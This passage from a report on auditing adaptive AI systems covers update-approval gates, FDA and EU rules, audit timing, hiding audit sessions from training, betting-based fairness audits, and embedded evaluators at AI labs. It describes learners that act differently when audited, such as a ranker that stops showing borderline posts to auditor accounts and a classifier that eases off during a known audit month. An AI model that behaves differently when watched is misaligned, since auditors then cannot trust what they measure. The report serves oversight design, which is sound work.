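Because the gate stops at the first failure, it can use the full allowance for each comparison without raising the overall chance of a wrong approval. The window is a compromise, because with an unlimited window the gate would use up its allowance and never get any back, so it would eventually approve almost nothing.

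The second policy tolerates occasional bad approvals if the system is improving overall. It uses benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no margin for loss. The policy controls two ratios:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

With a limit of 0.2 and no new benchmarks in the window, the gate's expected number of bad approvals can be at most 0.2. With four new benchmarks, it can be as high as one, so a developer with a record of real improvements gets faster approvals. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals in the denominator because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

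They compared the policies in simulations with a margin of five points, running each setting 50 times. In one setting the proposed versions slowly got worse, much as in the 20-update example. In another the versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end of the simulations.

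| Policy | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve and decline by turns |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest model | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Control the bad approval count | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Control the two ratios | 78.0% | 79.9% |

Each simple comparison policy did badly in one setting, while the two controlled policies did well in both. The first setting is more relevant to a learner that is working around an intervention.

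Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies reduce bio-creep without much loss of useful updates. Their results support this better for the systems' final performance than for the time taken to reach it. In a third setting, the developer retrained one model on a growing body of data, and every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity and specificity of about 95%. But averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 82.5% under the controlled policies and 92.2% when the operator released every update without testing it. Small improvements take a lot of data to confirm, and patients use the older version in the meantime.

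The guarantees also assume that the same versions stay better over time. When the simulated population changed so that versions kept overtaking one another, the policy that controls the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Even with a stable population, Feng and colleagues note that these policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years and use an automatic gate in between.

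### Approving updates while conditions change

In the 2020 paper, Feng replaces the fixed policy with learning-to-approve, a method that learns how cautious to be. It runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from one that releases every update immediately to one that rejects every version. Each strategy recommends how much weight to give each version's prediction. It can also recommend making no prediction (abstaining), so that a doctor might decide instead. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, δ, on the same scale as prediction errors.

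After each period, the method checks how each strategy would have done on new cases with known outcomes, and adjusts its trust in that strategy:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

Here λ, which averaged 1.6 in the simulations, sets how fast the method reacts. At that value, if two strategies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period, the better one holds 58% of their combined weight after one period and 96% after ten.

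Because the method can always abstain, it can try risky strategies without unlimited losses. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, its average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin. The proof requires a known limit on how far conditions can shift from one period to the next, but within that limit the shifts may be responses to the model, so the result is relevant to auto-induced shift. In one simulation, conditions changed every time a testing strategy approved a new version, so the version did worse than abstaining would have. Learning-to-approve responded by abstaining more often.

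The version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulated settings. On the intensive-care data, the developer retrained the model every quarter, and releasing every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075. Learning-to-approve came close, at about 0.08, and moved steadily towards releasing every update. An operator couldn't have known in advance that untested updates would be safe on this data.

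Two of the method's requirements would be hard to meet outside medicine. It needs the true outcome for a random sample of all cases in every period, but a fraud system normally gets no outcome for the payments it blocks. It also needs someone to take over the cases on which the model abstains. In the card-fraud data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators could check fewer than one transaction in a thousand, so a model that abstained on even 1% would overwhelm them. The guarantee also covers only the loss the operator has chosen to measure. If that loss is missed clicks, the method will quickly approve a ranker that gets more clicks by promoting new borderline posts.

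### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require makers of medical AI to lock their algorithms and apply again before any significant change. Manufacturers can now ask it to approve a series of changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan has three parts:

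- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any change that follows it exactly. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell. A plan may also cover automatic updates and versions that adapt to a particular hospital or patient.

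The guidance addresses bio-creep. An earlier edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. In one example, the manufacturer of a patient monitor wants fewer false alarms. The retrained model must reduce them significantly while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is one percentage point, any series of updates that lowered the true sensitivity below 89% would eventually fail an accurate test.

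This double comparison still allows a system to lose its gains. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity rises to 95% and each later update lowers it by one point while reducing false alarms. Six updates can lower it to 89%, with each version within a point of the previous one and no more than a point below the original. Under Feng and colleagues' proposed rule, the 95% version would remain one of the references, so sensitivity could not fall below 94%.

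Under the FDA's most common procedure, a company that wants to sell a new device shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes. But Brown and Szewczyk point out that once the FDA has examined an updated version and given it its own clearance, that version can become the reference for other companies' devices.

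If a change fails its tests, the FDA expects the company to record the failure and leave the change out, unless the cause is unrelated to the plan. Companies should keep test data away from the model's developers and, if they reuse the data, explain how they prevent developers from learning too much about it. The guidance also suggests criteria for restoring an earlier version and a plan for monitoring the device in use.

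A recommender's operator could adopt the same approach, for example with a plan that permits monthly retraining on clicks, forbids new inputs, and caps borderline posts at two above the first-day level. The ban on new inputs wouldn't stop the ranker in the 30-slot feed, because the ranker found the undetected posts through ordinary retraining. The cap would, but only if the operator had foreseen the problem and could count the posts.

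### European and US banking rules

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, a change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification, and so needs no new assessment, if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act sets no rule on whether later versions must be compared with the first version or the latest one, so a provider could document a process that allows bio-creep.

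Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. This would apply to a loan model that rejects most applicants from one district and then has too few repayment records to correct its estimate. The rule fits less well when a system learns something accurate that weakens a correction, as when the ranker learns that undetected posts draw 9%.

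Neither provision applies yet. An amending regulation postponed the Act's high-risk obligations and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, the rules will not cover many deployed learners. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, and it has no general entry for video recommenders or moderation classifiers.

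US bank supervisors leave more to the banks. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it covers other AI models. These would include a typical fraud classifier.

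The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", which it describes as critical analysis by objective experts, from a model's development to its monitoring in use. Such experts could insist that a bank test each retrained model against its earlier versions. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A bank that retrains its fraud model every night, with no check that can block a bad update, would therefore not face criticism for that alone, although its loan models must still comply with anti-discrimination laws.

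## How often to audit, and whether to announce it

A harmful update that passes every release test stays in use until a later check finds it. If that check is an audit, how long the harm lasts depends on when audits take place and how likely each one is to detect the update.

### How long a harmful change goes unfound

Suppose audits take place every T days, and each has a probability q of catching a harmful change. If the change is equally likely to start on any day, the next audit comes T/2 days later on average. Catching the change takes 1/q audits on average, so 1/q − 1 of them miss it, and each miss adds another T days. The expected delay is

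T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

If audits happen every 120 days and each has an 80% chance of catching the change, the average delay before detection is 90 days. A system that updates every five hours would go through 432 updates in that time.

The formula assumes that the change persists until an audit catches it, and that each audit has a fresh 80% chance of doing so. The first assumption fails if, for example, a recommender promotes harmful videos for only ten days. An audit falls within those days one time in 12, so the chance of catching the problem is below 7%. The second fails if every audit leaves out the same cases. For example, a test with no Polish posts will always miss a harm that affects only those posts. If all misses were of this kind, audits would find 80% of harmful changes after an average of 60 days and never find the rest.

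The choice of dates matters too. The table compares three schedules with the same number of audits, each with an 80% chance of catching the change.

| Schedule | Expected delay | Updates in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Every 120 days | 90 days | 432 |
| A random day in each 120-day period | 98 days | 470 |
| The same small chance every day, averaging one audit in 120 days | 150 days | 720 |

Audits on random dates take longer to catch a change because the gaps between them vary, and a change is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one.

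Adding an immediate audit after every large update can shorten the delay when a change is sudden. If a harmful change arrives in such an update, and the extra audit has an 80% chance of finding it that day, the expected delay falls from 90 days to 18. But a trigger that fires only when a single update changes 1% of decisions will miss a series of updates that each change 0.025%. A trigger that compares the current system with the last audited version could fire after 40 of those updates, in just over eight days.

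Continuous monitoring usually means a weaker check that runs far more often. A daily check with a 5% chance of catching the change would take 19.5 days on average to find it, but a check that measures the wrong thing would never find it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes continuous monitoring from calendar reviews, scheduled challenges and event-triggered reassessments, because they differ in what they establish as well as how often they happen.

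### When the system adapts to its audits

All these figures assume q stays the same. If the system or its operator adapts to the audits and q falls to 0.4, the delay with an audit every 120 days rises from 90 days to 240. If q falls to 0.2, the delay is 540 days, or 2,592 updates.

The chance of detection may also keep falling. Suppose it starts at 80% and halves after every audit that misses the change. The first three audits together find 90% of harmful changes, but about 8% are never found, however many audits follow.

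If announcing audit dates lowers q, the chance that an audit detects the adaptation, then random dates can lead to faster detection even though some gaps between audits are longer. Unannounced audits that are equally likely on any day, average one every 120 days and have a q of 0.8 take an average of 150 days to detect the adaptation. Announced audits held exactly every 120 days take longer than that if their q is below 0.57.

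### The economics of inspection timing

Economists have studied the same choice for regulators who inspect firms. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm can make high quality more likely through costly effort that nobody else can see. It earns more when its reputation is better, and an inspection reveals its quality to the public. The regulator pays for each inspection and commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect.

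Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore makes full effort if, at every moment,

the expected value of e^(−(r + λ)τ) ≥ k(r + λ)/λ

Here τ is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort.

With yearly rates of r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and k = 0.45, the right-hand side is one half. If inspection dates are fixed, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator must inspect every 8.3 months. If dates are random, with a constant chance of inspection, the incentive never weakens, and an average of one inspection a year is enough, which is 31% fewer than with fixed dates.

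Random inspections are less useful if the regulator mainly wants information. An inspection shortly after the last one reveals little, because quality has had little time to change. Varas and colleagues prove that periodic reviews are best when information matters most, and random inspections are best when incentives do. In intermediate cases, the best rule can combine the two. The firm gets a period with no inspections, then faces some chance of one on the day the period ends, and a constant chance from then on.

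A related economic model leads to a different conclusion for some kinds of work. In this model, a project can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and a worker who fails an inspection loses the project. If effort mainly brings breakthroughs closer, as in research, inspections at regular intervals are cheapest, because a researcher who shirks prolongs the project and so is likely to still be working on it at the next inspection. If effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as in guarding a power plant, and inspections always detect shirking, random dates are cheapest. A distant inspection is a weak deterrent in this case because shirking may cause a breakdown first, so the worker must always face some chance of an early inspection. Random dates also help if a worker can hide past shirking by working hard just before a known date.

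These results hold only if the regulator keeps to its rule. Once a firm expects random inspections and behaves well, the regulator may be tempted to save money by skipping them. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator that wants a firm to comply and to report its own failures. In the best arrangement, the regulator inspects periodically but stops while the firm is reporting non-compliance. A regulator that can't commit to a rule gains nothing from randomising inspections in this setting.

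US nursing homes provide evidence on how much the predictability of inspections matters. Inspectors arrive unannounced, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so managers can guess when to expect them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, combined daily payroll records with patients' medical assessments. They found that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and that patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

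Gandhi and colleagues then used these data to model the homes' behaviour, and estimated that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the dates unpredictable would raise that number by 10%, as much as carrying out 10% more inspections, but would give regulators 2.7% less information in an average week. Regulators have not tried this, so the gain is a prediction from the model.

### What carries over to a learning algorithm

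A loan model normally has no information about when an audit is due, so there is one less reason to audit it on random dates. Structural inspections are similar, since a beam corrodes at the same rate whatever the inspection schedule. For a single component, *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that regular inspections, or inspections triggered by a fixed risk threshold, cost about as much as the best plan researchers could compute. An auditor of a learner that can't react to audits should also prefer fixed dates, because they give the shortest delay in finding problems.

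However, a learner can respond to dates that appear in its data. Suppose a moderation classifier receives the month as an input, and an audit every March doubles the penalty for wrongful removals. The classifier will learn to remove fewer posts in March. One audit could be enough for it to learn this, because a month contains thousands of moderation decisions.

The operator's staff are more likely to know when audits will happen. They can put off a risky retraining until an audit is over, or check more labels just before one. The economic models apply to them much as they do to a nursing-home manager, so the timing of audits should depend on how much the system's safety relies on the staff's continuing work. However, a random date won't help if the learner responds to what audit requests look like, since it can respond the same way whenever they arrive.

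### Keeping audit sessions out of training

If audit sessions enter a system's training data, they can teach it to behave differently in audits. In the 30-slot feed, the ranker ended up showing 25 borderline posts with an engagement rate of 9%. Suppose an auditor opens 100 test accounts, one after another. The auditor clicks on ordinary posts at the usual 6% rate but never on borderline ones, to avoid promoting them.

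If the ranker keeps separate estimates for accounts of this type, each skip of a borderline post slightly lowers its estimate for that post. Under the update rule from the start of the report, 41 skips lower the estimate from 9% to below 6%, and the ranker stops showing the post to these accounts. The first 41 accounts are shown 25 borderline posts each, and the other 59 are shown none. The audit's average is therefore about 10 per account, while ordinary users still see 25.

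To prevent this, the operator has to leave audit sessions out of training. If the system retrains monthly, the auditor can hand over the list of test accounts after the audit and before the next retraining, so the operator gets no advance notice. Leaving these sessions out doesn't give the learner the incentive Composer had when Cursor discarded its failed tool calls, because the auditor decides which sessions to drop and the model's behaviour doesn't affect the choice.

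A system that updates after every interaction would already have learned from the audit sessions by then, so the operator would need to tag them in advance in a way that the training software can read but the ranker can't. But a tag also lets the operator identify the auditor's requests. To check that the operator treats tagged requests normally, the auditor can send some requests without the tag and compare the results.

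The auditor could also test a copy of the system and discard everything the copy learns. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that it may be hard to verify that a reproduced environment matches the one in use, because companies keep changing their models, tools and permissions.

Audit results can leak into training as well. If an auditor gives the operator every case the system got wrong, the operator may correct those cases and little else. The auditor can instead split 1,000 test cases at random, disclose the results for 500 and keep the rest secret. Suppose the system fails 6% of the cases in each half before the correction. If it then fails none of the disclosed cases but still fails 5% of the secret ones, the correction has barely affected cases the operator hadn't seen.

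### Holding back a comparison group

An audit of the current system alone can't show whether an intervention is still working. The auditor also needs the two-run comparison, which the operator can make possible by never applying the intervention to one group of users and giving that group its own copy of the recommender.

Both groups have to be large. If harm rates are around 5%, detecting a one-percentage-point difference takes about 8,200 people in each group, assuming the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference.

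The main objection to a comparison group is that its members stay exposed to the harm. For a serious harm, the operator could instead run an unmodified copy that scores real requests but whose choices nobody sees. Since users can't react to those choices, the copy learns only from what the modified version shows them. The operator can use it to estimate the difference between the two versions, but not how the unmodified version would have developed with users of its own.

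### Looking at the data as often as necessary

Frequent audits also make false alarms more likely, because an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the auditor runs it. A regulator who tests a fair bank at this level on new data every month has a 46% chance of making at least one false accusation within a year. Repeatedly testing a growing set of data has a similar effect, and an auditor who continues indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

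Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by treating an audit as a series of bets against the claim that a system is fair. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before seeing each pair of decisions, one from group A and one from group B, the auditor chooses a bet between −1 and 1. The wealth then changes according to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (decision for A − decision for B))

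An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the groups have the same approval rate, no choice of bets can make the auditor richer on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the auditor's wealth ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who declares the system unfair only when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look and whenever they stop.

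Suppose a bank approves 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, and the auditor bets 0.4 every time. The auditor's wealth grows by 40% when the bank approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 40% when it approves only the one from B, and stays the same when both get the same answer. The table shows a run in which these outcomes occur at their expected rates.

| Pairs checked | Only A approved | Only B approved | Wealth |
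|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 14 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 21 | 9 | 11.8 |
| 74 | 26 | 11 | 22.9 |

The auditor can stop by the 74th pair and declare the bank unfair. If the law allowed a gap of ten percentage points, the auditor would subtract 0.1 from each difference and run a second game for a gap in the other direction. Each game would then have to reach 40, which would take about 350 pairs with well-chosen bets.

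The guarantee also holds if the bank retrains its model during the audit, as long as every version is fair. But a fixed bet can delay detection if a fair system later becomes unfair. If the bank approved both groups at 50% for the first 100 pairs, a bet of 0.4 would typically reduce the auditor's wealth to about 0.013. If the bank then became unfair, the auditor would need about 180 more pairs to raise it to 20. Chugg and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with a bet of zero and adjusting it based on earlier results. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, ordinary tests repeated without correction were sometimes faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%.

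*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to auditors who choose each case in light of earlier results. This is useful for finding the kinds of request on which a system fails. Suppose the system should answer at least 90% of every sizeable kind of request correctly, and the auditor suspects that it answers only 60% of one kind correctly. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a right one by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Three wrong answers in the first five cases bring the wealth to about 28, enough to reject the 90% claim at the 5% level. In the paper's experiments, 20 cases were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

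Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass can establish that the system works for every sizeable group only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing group that exists. A weak auditor could search for years without finding a group the system fails.

Other new tests respond only to changes that make a system perform worse, which would avoid alarms about harmless updates. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet applied these tests to the evidence used to govern AI.

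### Audit schedules in practice

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. With a q of 0.8, a yearly audit takes 274 days on average to catch a harmful change, and the platform then has up to three months to publish the report. In the first round, published in late 2024, several platforms received negative overall opinions. One failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion, so the overall result provides little information about the recommender. The audits check legal duties, such as whether a platform assesses its risks and offers a feed that doesn't use profiling, and a platform can meet those duties while its recommender changes every day.

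The reviews of Meta's housing ads were more frequent. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* lists five Guidehouse reports between June 2023 and October 2024, about four months apart. Each came out around two months after the period it covered, so a problem that began on 1 May 2024 would not have appeared in a report until 30 October.

Meta knew these dates in advance, but it had little to gain from behaving well only near a deadline, because the figures covered housing ads from the whole four months. However, a four-month average can hide a decline in the last month. From May to August 2024, 95.1% of ads were within the 10% limit for sex, against a target of 91.7%. If the share had been 95.1% for the first three months and 85% in the last, the average would have been 92.6%, and Meta would still have passed.

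AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test how the company monitors its AI agents. The visit exposed several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, though they had planned to spend only two. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

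Longer arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | Timing | Access | Company's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audits | At least yearly | Data and premises | Chooses and pays the auditor |
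| Guidehouse's reviews of Meta | Every four months | Totals for each ad | Proposed and paid the reviewer |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Ongoing | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions, but can't veto reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | First phase announced in November 2026 | Within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

The AI evaluators examine how the companies develop, use and monitor their models, whereas Guidehouse checked one measured result of a system in public use. A platform could host evaluators for its recommender in the same way. They could check whether the operator left audit sessions out of training, which nobody can see from a test account. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), usually a company's own staff can examine the whole system, independent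 auditors see part of it, and outside researchers see only inputs and outputs.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Assessors already inside the company can follow a correction through later updates. They can also make unannounced checks easily, whereas visitors may first need vetting, company laptops and supervision. If continuous assessment isn't feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after certain events. Outsiders often can't see those events, so the extra reviews depend on the company reporting them. Reviews at the company's discretion are weaker still, because it may invite evaluators when it expects good results.

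Keeping an evaluator on site full-time takes about four times as much of their time as three-week visits every quarter, which add up to 12 weeks a year. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a continuous presence may leave them less time for other tests. US regulators still maintain one at some high-risk businesses, with at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and permanent examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

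Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also become less independent. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the company's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. US law already bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. A similar rule could stop AI evaluators from being lenient with a company they hope to join.

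Researchers with test accounts can audit a company without an invitation, so the company can't choose the timing or edit their report. But it can block their accounts, as TikTok did during the repeated audits of its feed. Those audits also took about nine person-months, so a small team would struggle to repeat them more than once or twice a year.
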